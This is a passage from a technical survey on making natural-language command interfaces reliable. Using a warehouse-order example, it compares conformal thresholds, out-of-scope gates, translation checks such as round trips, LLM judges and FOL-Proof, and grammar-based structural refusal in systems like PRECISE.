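If a system has risk μ when it acts on every request, any method of reducing that risk to α must refuse at least a fraction (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the requests. Without the gate, the warehouse system gets 125 of 980 actions wrong. To reach 5%, it would have to refuse at least 80, even with a score that never ranks a wrong action above a right one. Real scores require more refusals, and often no threshold works. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with targets of 20% or less, and the best of three bounds could certify 80 of them.

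The condition about new requests is easy to break. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, such as trivia questions followed by questions people had typed into Google, the system missed its 10% target in 14 of 16 cases. These were severe tests, because the models got 40–84% wrong on the new data. Adjusting the threshold as errors came in did not help. The only method that met the target every time had to be given the right answer to every request, including those it had refused. A warehouse that calibrated on crowd workers' rewordings and then opened the system to its own staff would face a similar change in data, so it should calibrate on its staff's own messages.

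#### Who decides what counts as wrong

The guarantee also depends on the labels, as Liu, Qiao and colleagues showed in *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (September 2026). They sampled 50 SQL queries for each of 508 questions, scored each question by the share of its queries in the largest matching group, and set a conformal threshold for α = 10%. As is usual in this field, they counted a query as right if it returned the same table as the reference query on the one database supplied with the benchmark.

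Two different queries can return the same table by coincidence, so Liu and colleagues rechecked the answers on 24 to 59 extra databases for each original one. Across four models, the share of questions answered wrongly was 2.73 to 10.23 percentage points higher than the original labels had indicated. For two of the models, two SQL experts then judged the answers without seeing either set of labels.

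| Source of the labels | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| One database | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Suite of databases | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| Experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

The experts judged that a system with a nominal error limit of 10% answered 17–20% of the questions wrongly. The stricter automatic test was no safer a substitute for their judgement, since it understated one model's errors and overstated the other's. The experts considered only about 37% of the answers it rejected to be wrong. This was partly because of faulty reference queries, which Liu and colleagues estimate affect 17.5% of the questions. One query searches for "timmothy" in a database that stores the student's name as "Timmothy", so it finds nobody, and the test rejects a model that finds the student's phone number.

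Warehouse labels would avoid coincidental query matches, because a canonical sentence is either right or wrong. But somebody still has to decide which sentence, if any, expresses "top up bay 3 with red crates from bay 1". If the developer assumes that this always means 10 crates, the calibration will count a 10 that the user never specified as correct, and the guarantee will hold only for the developer's interpretation.

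### A gate for the gate

The scope check needs no training data, because the grammar accepts or rejects every possible string. Gates and confidence scores are learned from examples or calibrated on them, so a message unlike those examples can get any score. A developer could add a second gate to catch messages unlike the first gate's training data, but the second gate could also fail on messages unlike its own training data.

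Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that there is a more basic problem than a shortage of data. A distance gate tests whether a model's features for an input are far from those of its training inputs, and a confidence score tests whether the model is unsure which of its known answers applies. An input can be of a kind the model was never trained on and still pass both tests. They trained an image classifier on planes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had never required it to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped, and a distance score separated the dogs from the familiar images barely better than chance. Likewise, training a translator only on in-scope orders does not require it to learn what "unless" means.

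Pretrained models learn such distinctions, but a distance may give them little weight. Li and colleagues improved detection by more than ten points on average by keeping only the most useful features. However, choosing those features required examples of the foreign inputs, and features chosen for one kind often did worse on another. Adding a class for "anything else" had the same weakness. A classifier trained on cups and skyscrapers as examples of that class recognized bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice.

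In tests of 14 image models, confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar inputs also accepted an average of over 60% of foreign ones. A language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another accepted more than 90% of the inputs from two other datasets, but one of those datasets involves the same task, so accepting its inputs may do little harm. If the warehouse gate let through 60% of the 80 bad commands instead of 10%, the system would get 91 of 903 actions wrong, a risk of about 10%, and the gate would still refuse 45 in-scope requests.

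### Stacking checks

Suppose the developer adds a second gate that also misses 10% of the bad commands and refuses 5% of in-scope requests. If the two gates err independently, both miss a given bad command only 1% of the time, so about one of the 80 gets through instead of eight. But the share of in-scope requests refused by at least one gate rises to 9.75%. The system then makes about 41 mistakes in 813 actions, a risk of 5.1%. Compared with a single gate, it takes 9 fewer wrong actions and 41 fewer right ones.

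Independence is the best case for safety that a developer can reasonably hope for. If each gate misses a share m of the bad commands and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss

m² + ρm(1 − m).

| Correlation | Both gates miss | Bad commands that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.8 of 80 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 4.4 of 80 |
| 1 | 10% | 8 of 80 |

If the two gates' errors on out-of-scope requests have a correlation of 1, the second gate stops none of the out-of-scope requests that the first lets through. It may still reject in-scope requests that the first accepts, if the two gates make different mistakes on those.

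The forklift message suggests why misses would be correlated. It is worded like an ordinary order, so a distance gate, a probe and the translator itself would all miss it if they relied on its words. The available evidence on combined scores is also discouraging. When Li and colleagues combined a distance score with a confidence score, the result did not consistently beat either one alone. Kotte found only moderate correlations between confidence scores (0.31 to 0.58), but a learned combination improved the ranking of outputs by just 0.4 percentage points on average and never met a risk target that no single score could meet.

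Developers sometimes run checks in sequence to save money. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) describes a small classifier that handles the messages it scores with high confidence and passes the rest to a language model, which picks one of the most likely topics or marks the message as out of scope. The language model can't correct the classifier's high-confidence mistakes because it never receives those messages.

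The translator also learns to decline requests, so a gate's value depends on which ones the translator already declines. Suppose the gate catches 90 of the 100 out-of-scope requests when tested alone, and a better translator also declines 90. If their errors were independent, one request would get past both. But the ten that the gate misses could be the same ten that the translator accepts, and then the gate would only add false rejections. To find out, the developer has to run both on the same out-of-scope messages and count how many get past both, because multiplying their separate miss rates assumes that their errors are independent.

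## Checking the translation against the original sentence

Developers can compare the finished translation with what the user wrote instead of relying on a confidence score. A program can often test exactly whether two formal expressions mean the same thing, but no exact test exists for an English sentence and a formal expression. A check therefore needs either a second formal expression to compare with the translation or a learned component to judge the match.

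### Why a successful run proves little

Running the translation to see whether it works is simpler, but it can miss translation errors. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) shows why this happens in systems where a language model turns a problem into logic for a solver, a program that determines whether any values can make a set of formulas true. Suppose a problem asks for a number greater than 5 and the translator reverses the inequality. The solver reports "satisfiable" for both versions because there are also numbers less than 5.

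The same point holds for any check that uses only the solver's verdict. Let v(s) be the verdict on translation s, and let h(v(s)) be the check's score. If a right translation s⁺ and a wrong one s⁻ get the same verdict, then

h(v(s⁺)) = h(v(s⁻)),

so the check can't rank the right one above the wrong one, whatever the function h is.

In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained a model to translate engineering requirements into temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. During training, they rewarded the model for formulas that were neither contradictory nor trivially true. On new requirements, 86% of the model's formulas passed that test, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference formula.

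In the warehouse, a translator that swaps the bays produces "move 12 red crates from bay 3 to bay 1". If bay 3 is empty, the order fails and someone notices the mistake. If bay 3 happens to hold 12 red crates, the order runs normally, with no sign of the mistake.

### Translating back into English

A round-trip check gets its second formal expression by translating the first one back. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, do this in four steps:

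1. A language model translates the original sentence x into a formal expression y.
2. In a separate call, it translates y back into an English sentence x′.
3. In a third call, it translates x′ into a second formal expression y′.
4. A solver tests whether y and y′ are equivalent.

The evaluation used 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. When y and y′ differed, a language model identified the first faulty step and tried to repair it, up to three times. A separate model then judged how far x′ had drifted in meaning from x. Rules that still failed the solver's test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift as rules that passed, so the test gives some indication of whether the meaning was preserved.

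However, Amrollahi and colleagues warn that y and y′ can share the same wrong meaning. Suppose the first step drops the condition from the forklift message and produces "move 12 red crates from bay 1 to bay 3". The second step might write "Please move 12 red crates from bay 1 to bay 3", and the third would produce the same canonical sentence as the first, so the check would pass despite the error.

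The cause is that nothing after the first step uses the user's message. If T₂ and T₃ are the second and third translations, then

y′ = T₃(T₂(y)).

When T₂ and T₃ make no mistakes, y′ is equivalent to y even if y is wrong, so the check passes every translation. A mistake in T₂ or T₃ can also make the check fail and the system reject a correct translation.

Singh and colleagues found that a round-trip score ranked a correct translation above a wrong one only 57.8% of the time, little better than guessing. In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) tested round trips with the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 on correct formulas and on copies with one deliberate error, such as a missing negation. ProofWriter is a set of logic problems in simple English, and LongFaithCheck is Clark and Katz's own set of longer sentences.

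| Test set | Correct formulas accepted | Wrong formulas rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 90% | 22% |
| LongFaithCheck | 5% | 96% |

The round trip usually reproduced the starting formula for simple sentences, but the model made so many mistakes on long ones that almost none passed.

Comparing x with x′ makes better use of the back-translation because it includes the user's own words in the check. The forklift message contains "unless" but its back-translation does not, so a model comparing the two could detect the loss. (The system could also show x′ to the user as a gloss.) But this comparison relies on a trained model's judgement, which can be wrong. Clark and Katz had Qwen2.5 compare the sentences clause by clause. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of correct formulas accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected) was 97.6% on PrOntoQA, another set of simple generated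 problems, and 63.8% on LongFaithCheck.

### A language model as judge

A judge model checks whether the translation matches the message, without a back-translation. Clark and Katz tested three small open models as judges, and Qwen2.5 performed best on the deliberate errors. On ProofWriter, it accepted 80.1% of the correct formulas and rejected 97.8% of the wrong ones, a balanced accuracy of 89.0%. On LongFaithCheck, it accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but rejected only 49.9% of the wrong ones.

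We can roughly estimate what each check could do by applying the measured rates to the earlier count of 1,000 warehouse requests without a gate.

| Check | Source of the rates | Right actions | Wrong actions | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 855 | 125 | 12.8% |
| Round trip | ProofWriter | 772 | 98 | 11.2% |
| Judge | ProofWriter | 685 | 3 | 0.4% |
| Judge | LongFaithCheck | 845 | 63 | 6.9% |

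The judge could be excellent or mediocre on the warehouse messages, depending on which set of sentences they resemble. Even the ProofWriter figure is probably too high. The judge's balanced accuracy on ProofWriter fell from 89.0% to 65.1% when it assessed formulas written by language models instead of correct formulas with one planted error.

Larger models and special training help. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on 2,591 translations by language models and 732 planted errors. A solver had labelled each one by comparing it with a reference translation. In use, the judge needs no reference. It reads the problem and the translation, and its score is

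p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)),

where p(Yes) and p(No) are the probabilities it gives to those two answers. The score ranked right translations above wrong ones 96.1% of the time, compared with 86.3% for agreement among five samples.

On six other sets of logic problems, written in styles absent from the training data, the figure ranged from 64.2% to 96.4%. The judge had also learned the conventions of its references. On a group of disputed translations, it scored 90.7% when measured against the references, but 67.9% when measured against a language-model panel's reading of the problems. An ordinary language-model judge scored higher against the panel's reading, at 77.8%.

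A warehouse developer could easily train such a judge, because a program can take a correct pair of message and canonical sentence and swap the bays or change 12 to 13 in the canonical sentence. These edits would not teach the judge to detect a dropped condition, so the program also has to add conditions such as "unless the forklift is out" to messages while leaving the canonical sentences unchanged. The judge would then learn to detect the kinds of additions that the developer thought of.

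### Several translations that agree

Separate translators can also supply the extra formal expressions. Amazon sells a service that works this way, called Automated Reasoning checks, which Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) described in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. It tests whether a chatbot's answer follows from a company's written policy:

1. Language models turn the policy into logical rules, which experts can correct.
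2. Three language models separately translate the chatbot's answer into premises and a conclusion. "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes the premise that the visitor has at least $50 and the conclusion that the park admits the visitor.
3. A solver compares the three translations. If they don't all support the same claim, the service reports that the translation is ambiguous.
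4. If they do, the solver determines whether the conclusion follows from the premises and the policy.

In a later version of the paper, An, Bayless and colleagues tested the service on 563 question-and-answer pairs, three times each, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

| Result | One translation | Three translations that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Right approvals | 317 | 169 |
| Wrong approvals | 27 | 10 |
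| Share of valid answers approved | 28.0% | 14.9% |
| Share of approvals that were wrong | 7.8% | 5.6% |
| Soundness | 98.4% | 99.4% |

Amazon's main claim is that soundness exceeds 99%. An and colleagues define soundness as

1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions),

so a service that approved nothing would score 100%. They chose this measure because their customers want to know how often any given request leads to a wrong approval, and they report the share of valid answers approved alongside it. Someone who has just received an approval would care more about the 5.6%. Requiring agreement prevented 17 wrong approvals at the cost of 148 right ones.

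A language-model judge on its own came close to this. When three runs all had to approve an answer, they gave 366 right approvals and 30 wrong ones (7.6% wrong). The judge approved more than twice as many valid answers as the three translations did. The solver's advantage is that it produces a record of its reasoning that an auditor can check.

The ten wrong approvals happened even though all three translations agreed. Some of these errors may come from the policy rules, which nobody had corrected for this test. In a smaller test with an airline's refund policy, correcting the rules by hand for several hours removed both wrong approvals among 62 cases and raised the share of valid answers approved from 25.0% to 45.5%. Translating three times also slows the service, which takes 5 to 15 seconds on average to check an answer. That delay might annoy a warehouse worker who is waiting for the answer.

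How often translators agree depends on the text. In *NEUROSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) used two language models, each at two levels of randomness, to translate text into temporal logic. All four translations had the same meaning for 86.7% of robot instructions, which averaged 9 words, and for 25.0% of sections of Virginia's driving law, which averaged 273 words. Warehouse orders are much more like the robot instructions, so requiring translators to agree would probably block a smaller share of warehouse orders than of Amazon's policy answers.

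When the translations differ, NeuroSTAR finds sequences of events that one formula allows and another forbids, and asks a language model which of them the law allows. The translators then revise their formulas after seeing those decisions and each other's formulas, so their agreement from then on is no longer independent evidence. This process settled on a formula for 107 of the 108 driving laws, but one formula was trivially true. For each of the other 106, human reviewers examined one sequence of events that the formula forbids. They confirmed that the sequence broke the law for 89 formulas and counted the other 17 as failures, including any doubtful cases.

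#### Errors that translators share

Independent translators can also make the same mistake because they have to write in the same formal language. One Virginia law defines aggressive driving through a list of acts, including speeding and following too closely. NeuroSTAR reduced the list to a rule against "aggressive driving" because its fixed vocabulary had a single term for that but none for some of the details. Adding a translator with the same vocabulary would not restore those details.

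In the warehouse, three constrained translators may all drop the condition from the forklift message, just as repeated runs of one translator can. Saha and colleagues accept the risk of a shared error because, in their tests, all the translators were right together much more often than they were wrong together. That reasoning works for in-scope requests but not for out-of-scope ones, which have no correct canonical sentence, so any sentence the translators agree on is wrong.

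Using models from different companies may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Both studies used questions with a fixed list of answers, so some models would choose the same wrong answer by chance. A translation can usually go wrong in many more ways, but models that drop the same condition may still write the same sentence, because there is often only one obvious way to write what remains.

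### A grammar written by hand

Shared errors are less of a problem if the second formal expression doesn't come from a language model. Clark and Katz take it from the English Resource Grammar, a large set of rules for analysing English that linguists wrote by hand. Their system, FOL-Proof, checks translations into first-order logic, which expresses statements with symbols such as ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is"). It works as follows:

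1. A parser tests whether the language model's formula is well formed.
2. The English Resource Grammar analyses the original sentence and returns up to 20 analyses.
3. Another program works out the possible readings of each analysis, up to 120 in all.
4. A set of fixed rules, called an adapter, converts each reading into a formula. If the adapter has no rule for a construction, it skips that reading.
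5. The system matches names that differ only in form, such as "saw" and "see". It does not match synonyms.
6. A solver compares the language model's formula with the formula for each reading.

For example, "Every student saw a teacher" has two readings:

∀x (student(x) → ∃y (teacher(y) ∧ saw(x, y)))

∃y (teacher(y) ∧ ∀x (student(x) → saw(x, y))).

In the first reading, each student may have seen a different teacher, while in the second, all the students saw the same one. To compare the language model's formula φ with a reading ψ, the solver searches for a situation that makes ¬(φ ↔ ψ) true, meaning that one formula is true and the other false. If no such situation exists, the formulas are equivalent.

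FOL-Proof then gives one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Certified | The formula is equivalent to at least one reading |
| Not derivable | The search was complete, and no reading that the adapter could convert is equivalent |
| Abstain | The search was incomplete, the adapter lacked a rule, or the solver ran out of time |
| Invalid candidate | The formula is malformed |

In the test with planted errors, FOL-Proof accepted every correct formula and rejected every wrong one among 25,881 formulas from ProofWriter, 36,749 from PrOntoQA and 2,000 from LongFaithCheck. The best language-model judge had a balanced accuracy of 89.0%, 96.5% and 74.4% on the same three sets. However, the ProofWriter result covers only sentences that FOL-Proof could analyse. When Clark and Katz gave it the correct formulas for all of ProofWriter's sentences, it certified 77.8% and abstained on the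 rest.

FOL-Proof's verdicts on formulas written by language models matched the reference at least 99.7% of the time on all four test sets. It wrongly accepted 52 formulas, all because the grammar allows readings that people rarely intend. For example, "cats are not dogs" can technically mean that not every cat is a dog, and FOL-Proof would certify a formula with that meaning. A certificate therefore shows that the sentence can have the formula's meaning, but the user may have meant something else.

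#### One uncertified sentence blocks the problem

Clark and Katz also had a program answer a logic question only if FOL-Proof had certified the question and every premise. The table compares this setup with a system that used the first translation that ran.

| Test set | Right answers without the gate | Share of answers that were wrong | Right answers with the gate | Share of answers that were wrong |
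|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 76.5% | 14.8% | 25.5% | 0% |
| RuleTaker | 85.3% | 11.6% | 70.2% | 0% |
| PrOntoQA | 51.1% | 1.4% | 56.7% | 0% |

Correct answers are reported as a share of all questions. Every answer that passed the gate was correct, but the gate left about three quarters of the ProofWriter questions unanswered. On PrOntoQA, it increased the number of correct answers because three models had translated each sentence and the gate could select a certified translation, while the other system used the first one that ran.

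Coverage is low because a problem contains many sentences and a single failure blocks all of it. If FOL-Proof certifies each sentence with probability c, independently of the others, it passes a problem of n sentences with probability cⁿ. With c = 0.95 and n = 16,

0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.44,

so it would block more than half of the problems. To pass 95% of them, it would have to certify 99.7% of the sentences. In practice, failures may cluster in the same problems, in which case more of the others would get through. A warehouse order is usually one sentence, so the same 95% would block only one order in 20.

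#### From generated sentences to users' own words

Nobody has yet tested FOL-Proof on sentences that users wrote freely. Programs generated the test sentences in a restricted form of English, so the results give little evidence of how the method would cope with users' own wording. Each domain also needed its own adapter rules, because "the cat" is the name of an individual in one test set and "cat" is a category in another. The basic rules exclude words like "may" and "must", most relative clauses and pronouns that refer to something earlier in a text. The translators were small models of at most about 7 billion parameters, so a stronger one would probably raise the number of certified sentences. But it would not help with sentences that the grammar or the adapter can't handle, and these are likely to be much more common in ordinary writing.

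FOL-Proof doesn't match synonyms. If a user asks to "take 12 red crates out of bay 1 and put them in bay 3" and the canonical sentence has only "move", FOL-Proof would reject the request unless a developer had written a rule connecting taking and putting with moving. Other wordings would need their own rules.

FOL-Proof would work better on the forklift message. The grammar analyses the whole sentence, including "unless the forklift is out", so none of its readings should be equivalent to an order without the condition. If the adapter has no rule for "unless", FOL-Proof abstains. It is the only check described here that blocks this message without relying on a language model to notice the missing condition.

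FOL-Proof can also help correct a translation. Clark and Katz gave a language model three attempts to fix each of 500 formulas that FOL-Proof had rejected. The model produced a certified formula in 4.8% of cases when told only that its formula had failed, 22.8% when given a short diagnosis, and 62.6% when the prompt included the grammar's own formulas. In the last case, the grammar has already produced the translation and the model mostly has to copy it. A developer with a grammar that good could consider a translator without a language model, such as the early database interface PRECISE.

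## Refusing by construction

PRECISE answers questions by matching each word to something in a database. If a word has no match, PRECISE can't write a query, so it refuses and asks the user to rephrase. It refuses without using a confidence score or threshold. *Towards a Theory of Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Popescu, Etzioni and Kautz, 2003) defines which questions PRECISE can answer and proves that it answers them correctly, provided that its dictionary and grammatical analysis are right.

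### Matching every word

PRECISE has a lexicon of the words and phrases that can refer to each table, column and value in a database. A program builds the lexicon from the names in the database and adds synonyms from a general dictionary, so "system" and "platform" can both refer to a column called Platform. PRECISE ignores a short, fixed list of words such as "the" and "a".

Popescu and colleagues call a question semantically tractable if PRECISE can match it to the database in a way that meets five conditions:

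1. Every word, apart from the ignored ones, belongs to exactly one phrase from the lexicon.
2. Each phrase refers to a different element of the database.
3. Each column that the question names goes with a value, and the grammar of the sentence connects the two.
4. Each table that the question names goes with one of its own columns or values, again with a grammatical connection.
5. A question word such as "what" stands for the value the user wants.

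Their example is the question "What are the HP jobs on a Unix system?", asked of a table of jobs with columns for description, company and platform. "HP" could be a company or a platform, but "Unix" can only be a platform. Each column can take only one value, so "HP" must be the company. PRECISE finds such matches with a maximum-flow algorithm, which finds the most that can pass through a network of pipes with limited capacity. One unit of flow starts at each of the words "what", "HP" and "Unix" and passes through the elements that word could refer to. If "HP" were matched to the platform column, "Unix" would have no column left, and only two of the three units would get through.

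When more than one query fits, PRECISE prompts the user to choose. For example, "systems analyst" might mean a job title or an analyst who works in the area of systems.

The theorem is that PRECISE returns every valid query for a tractable question and no invalid ones. It rejects all other questions. A query is valid here if it meets the conditions, given the lexicon and the grammatical analysis, so the proof covers only the matching. PRECISE rejected "What are some of the neighborhoods of Chicago?" because its lexicon did not contain "neighborhood". The lexicon contained all the words in a question about the population density of major cities, but PRECISE rejected that question too, because the database gave densities only for states.

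Students asked several hundred questions about each of three databases, and PRECISE answered 97% of the restaurant questions, 88% of the job questions and 77.5% of the geography questions. All its queries agreed with the ones an expert wrote by hand. Microsoft's English Query and a system trained on example questions both made mistakes. The trained system, for instance, skipped any unfamiliar words. When Popescu and colleagues collected 70 new questions for each database, the trained system's precision fell by an average of 5.6%, while PRECISE still made no mistakes.

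### Where the guarantee depends on other parts

PRECISE gets its grammatical analysis from a learned parser. In *Modern Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, Popescu, Armanasu and colleagues measured how much this matters, using 448 questions about air travel from the ATIS benchmark.

| Source of the grammatical analysis | Right query among those returned |
|---|---|
| Parser trained on newspaper text | 61.9% |
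| Same parser, with corrections from the lexicon | 89.7% |
| Parser retrained on 150 questions, with corrections | 94.0% |
| Parser's output corrected by hand | 95.8% |

For "What are flights from Boston to Chicago on Monday?", the parser connected "on Monday" to Chicago. The lexicon specifies that "on" can connect a flight to a day but not a city to a day, so PRECISE attached the phrase to "flights" instead. The percentages don't separate refusals from wrong queries, so it isn't clear how often a parsing error led to a wrong answer. Popescu and colleagues warn that PRECISE will misinterpret a question if the user uses a word in a sense that isn't in the lexicon.

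Other researchers found it hard to reproduce the original coverage. *Replication and Generalization of PRECISE* (Minock and Everling, 2015) rebuilt the system from the published descriptions and tested it on 448 of the geography questions, leaving out those with superlatives, averages or negation. The rebuilt system answered 162 (36%) and returned no wrong queries. It rejected the other 286 for the following reasons.

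| Reason for rejection | Questions |
|---|---|
| No question word | 94 |
| Several different queries fitted | 89 |
| No one-to-one match with the database | 45 |
| A match that broke another condition | 41 |
| Unknown word | 17 |

A request that starts with "list" instead of "what" has no question word, but its meaning can be clear. Many of these refusals therefore came from the system's narrow rules rather than the database's limits. Minock and Everling talked to Popescu and then built a new version that did much better, though they had not finished testing it. They also had to write much of the lexicon by hand. The automatic method could pick up "state" as a synonym for "point", which would cause trouble in a database with a column for each state's lowest point.

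COVER, a later system (Minock, 2017), handled 89% of all 880 geography questions, compared with 77% for PRECISE. But a question counted as handled if the right query was anywhere in the set that COVER returned. The median set had two queries and the average had 7.6, so users would often have to choose.

#### From questions to commands

*A Reliable Natural Language Interface To Household Appliances* (Yates, Etzioni and Weld, 2003) extended PRECISE to commands, which are closer to warehouse orders. The resulting system, EXACT, controlled a simulated telephone with an answering machine. PRECISE turned a sentence into a desired change in the phone's state, and a planner searched for a sequence of button presses that would produce exactly that change. This prevented some harmful shortcuts. For example, the phone had a button that deleted all messages, but EXACT could not use it for "Delete all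 my old messages" if there were also new messages to keep.

EXACT refused any sentence with an unknown word. If it could interpret a sentence but the planner found no way to carry it out, EXACT could tell the user that the phone did not support the request. It interpreted 50 of 61 test sentences (82%), all 50 correctly. Yates and colleagues had left out 11 other sentences that only implied a command, such as "It's too loud". If those count as refusals, coverage was 69%. Even with no errors in 50 interpretations, the true error rate could be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

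### A language model in front of a fixed core

Wu describes a four-component design that uses a language model for conversation and ordinary code for the final matching. It comes from a system Wu led at Apple, which sales staff used for about two years to ask about sales and stock.

| Component | Task | May it use a language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | Fills in a record of what the user has specified and leaves the rest blank | Yes |
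| Elicitor | Decides what to ask the user next and how to word it | Yes |
| Grounder | Matches the record to a question the system can answer, or reports failure | No |
| Compiler | Turns that question into a database query, always in the same way | No |

A language model can therefore influence which question the system answers, but it never produces the answer. Wu suggests the same division for systems that act, though nobody has tested it. A model could influence which action the system proposes but not which one it executes.

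The grounder must return either a question or an explicit failure for every record, never an approximation. Wu argues that a language model can't do this, because other software can't distinguish its failures from its answers. That claim is slightly too strong, since a language model can write "unsupported" and a program can recognize the word. But the language model has to learn when to write it, whereas a matching program reports failure whenever nothing matches.

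The conversation can then go three ways:

- If the record matches a question, the system restates the question and waits for the user's approval.
- If something is missing, the system asks for it. When this stops making progress, it lists the closest questions that it can answer.
- If the details conflict, the system names the conflict and asks the user to resolve it.

The answerable questions came from a pool of a few thousand templates, such as "What are the [product sales] by [store class] in [city]?" For each template, someone who knew the data had specified which table to use and how to add up the figures. Wu acknowledges that a mistake in these specifications would produce wrong answers without warning.

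The fixed pool helps most when a request seems clear but is ambiguous. In Wu's example, some stores are both "premium-tier" and "standard authorized". Suppose a city's premium stores sold 300 phones and its standard stores sold 500, and both totals include the same 100 phones, sold by stores in both classes. A request for sales across both classes could mean 800, which counts those 100 phones twice, or 700, which counts them once. A language model writing its own query would probably return one of these numbers, and either would look plausible. Wu's system had no template for two overlapping classes, so it prompted the user to request one class at a time.

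Wu calls this structural abstention. Requests that the system can't answer have no representation in its core, so it can refuse them without estimating its own reliability. Wu uses "statistical abstention" for methods that do need such an estimate, including confidence scores and conformal thresholds.

There is little evidence that the design works. Wu gives no figures for accuracy, coverage, speed or use, and the team never counted how often the system answered directly, asked for more details or listed alternatives. No one has measured whether users notice more errors with this design than with a language model that writes queries.

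The team began replacing the fixed core with a pipeline in which a language model looks up names with software tools and then writes the query. Wu considers this consistent with the original idea, because the database still does the arithmetic and the tool calls leave a partial record. The new pipeline has broader coverage, but refusal is no longer automatic, and Wu's comparison lists its failure mode as "fluent wrong answer".

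### The forklift message in Wu's design

A system can leave a meaning out of its representation and still not refuse, as happened when constrained decoding dropped the condition from the forklift message. Wu's design can lose the condition too:

1. The interpreter records 12 red crates, bay 1 as the start and bay 3 as the destination. The record has no field for a condition, so "unless the forklift is out" leaves no trace.
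2. The details don't conflict, because the bays differ.
3. The grounder finds a template for moving items, with every slot filled, and reports success.
4. The system displays "Move 12 red crates from bay 1 to bay 3?"
5. If the worker approves, the compiler produces the order.

The grounder works correctly here, but it never receives the condition. Wu forbids the interpreter to invent values but doesn't require it to report what it leaves out, and nothing in the design would enforce either rule on a language model. Only the worker can catch the error, by noticing at step 4 that the condition is missing.

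The design handles some other messages better. "Red crates to bay 3" leaves two blanks in the record, so the system asks for the number and the starting bay instead of making them up. The question about tomorrow's night shift fills in almost nothing, so the worker gets a list of possible orders.

"Hold 12 red crates in bay 1 for the bay 3 team" is more dangerous. Wu's system chose a template by comparing the kinds of detail in the record with the template's slots and measuring how similar the sentences were. This message contains a number, an item and two bays, the same details that a move order needs. If the pool has no template for holding items, only the move template fits. A similarity score could rule that template out only if there were a minimum score, which would again be a confidence threshold.

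A developer could fix this by giving the record a field for the action. An interpreter that doesn't recognize "hold" should then leave the field blank, and the system would ask what to do with the crates. But a language model might still fill in "move".

Wu's system also filled in some missing details itself. If a user who usually asked about one city typed "phone sales yesterday", it could assume that city. The restated question would include the city's name, so a careful user could correct a wrong guess.

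### Accounting for every content word

PRECISE would refuse the forklift message if its lexicon lacked "unless". The same principle works with other translators. Suppose a translator turns a message into the canonical sentence s, and would still produce s if one word were removed from the message. Both translations can be right only if that word makes no difference to the meaning. So some part of s must express each word in the message, except words the developers have decided make no difference.

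The same reasoning works in the other direction. If part of s does not correspond to anything in the message, the translator has added it. A system should therefore act on s only if:

- every word in the message is on a fixed list of words to ignore, or belongs to a phrase that the lexicon links to some part of s, and
- every part of s has a link to some phrase in the message.

An ordinary program can check both conditions by looking up phrases, so the translator can still be a language model. The lexicon might link "take" and "shift" to "move", "out of" to "from", and "a dozen" to "12". If the lexicon has no other relevant entries, the program would find these problems.

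| Message | Unexplained words | Unexplained parts of the order |
|---|---|---|
| "shift a dozen red crates from bay 1 over to bay 3 unless the forklift is out" | "unless", "forklift" | none |
| "move 12 red crates from bay 1 to bay 3 but leave any damaged ones" | "leave", "damaged" | none |
| "top up bay 3 with red crates from bay 1" | "top up" | "move", "10" |
| "hold 12 red crates in bay 1 for the bay 3 team" | "hold", "team" | "move" |
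| "move 12 red crates from bay 4 two bays along" | "two", "along" | "bay 6" |

The rule catches all five without estimating how likely each translation is to be right. Unlike FOL-Proof, it doesn't need a complete grammar of English. But it would also refuse "please take 12 red crates out of bay 1 and put them in bay 3" until the developers had dealt with "please", "and", "put" and "them". It would refuse "Take all 12 red crates from bay 1 to bay 3" because of "all", even if bay 1 held exactly 12.

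The program can at least name the words it couldn't translate. Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch (1995), in *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, noted that users often can't tell whether a system has rejected their wording or doesn't cover the subject at all. Some keep rephrasing questions about salaries when the database has no salary data. A message that names "unless" as the problem would show the worker what to change. *Flash-Fusion* (2025), a system for questions about sensor data, also names the concepts it can't link to a field or calculate from existing fields.

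#### Learning the lexicon without guessing

Developers don't have to write every entry by hand. Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, trained a translator that answers only when every mapping consistent with its training examples gives the same result. Suppose it has learned the translations of "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa". It can then work out a new one by adding and subtracting:

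area of Ohio = cities in Ohio − cities in Iowa + area of Iowa.

All consistent mappings must agree on this, because the words cancel out. They can't all agree on a sentence with a new word such as "unless", because the examples don't limit what that word might contribute, so the translator outputs "don't know". It can also learn that "please" makes no difference if the training data contains the same order with and without it.

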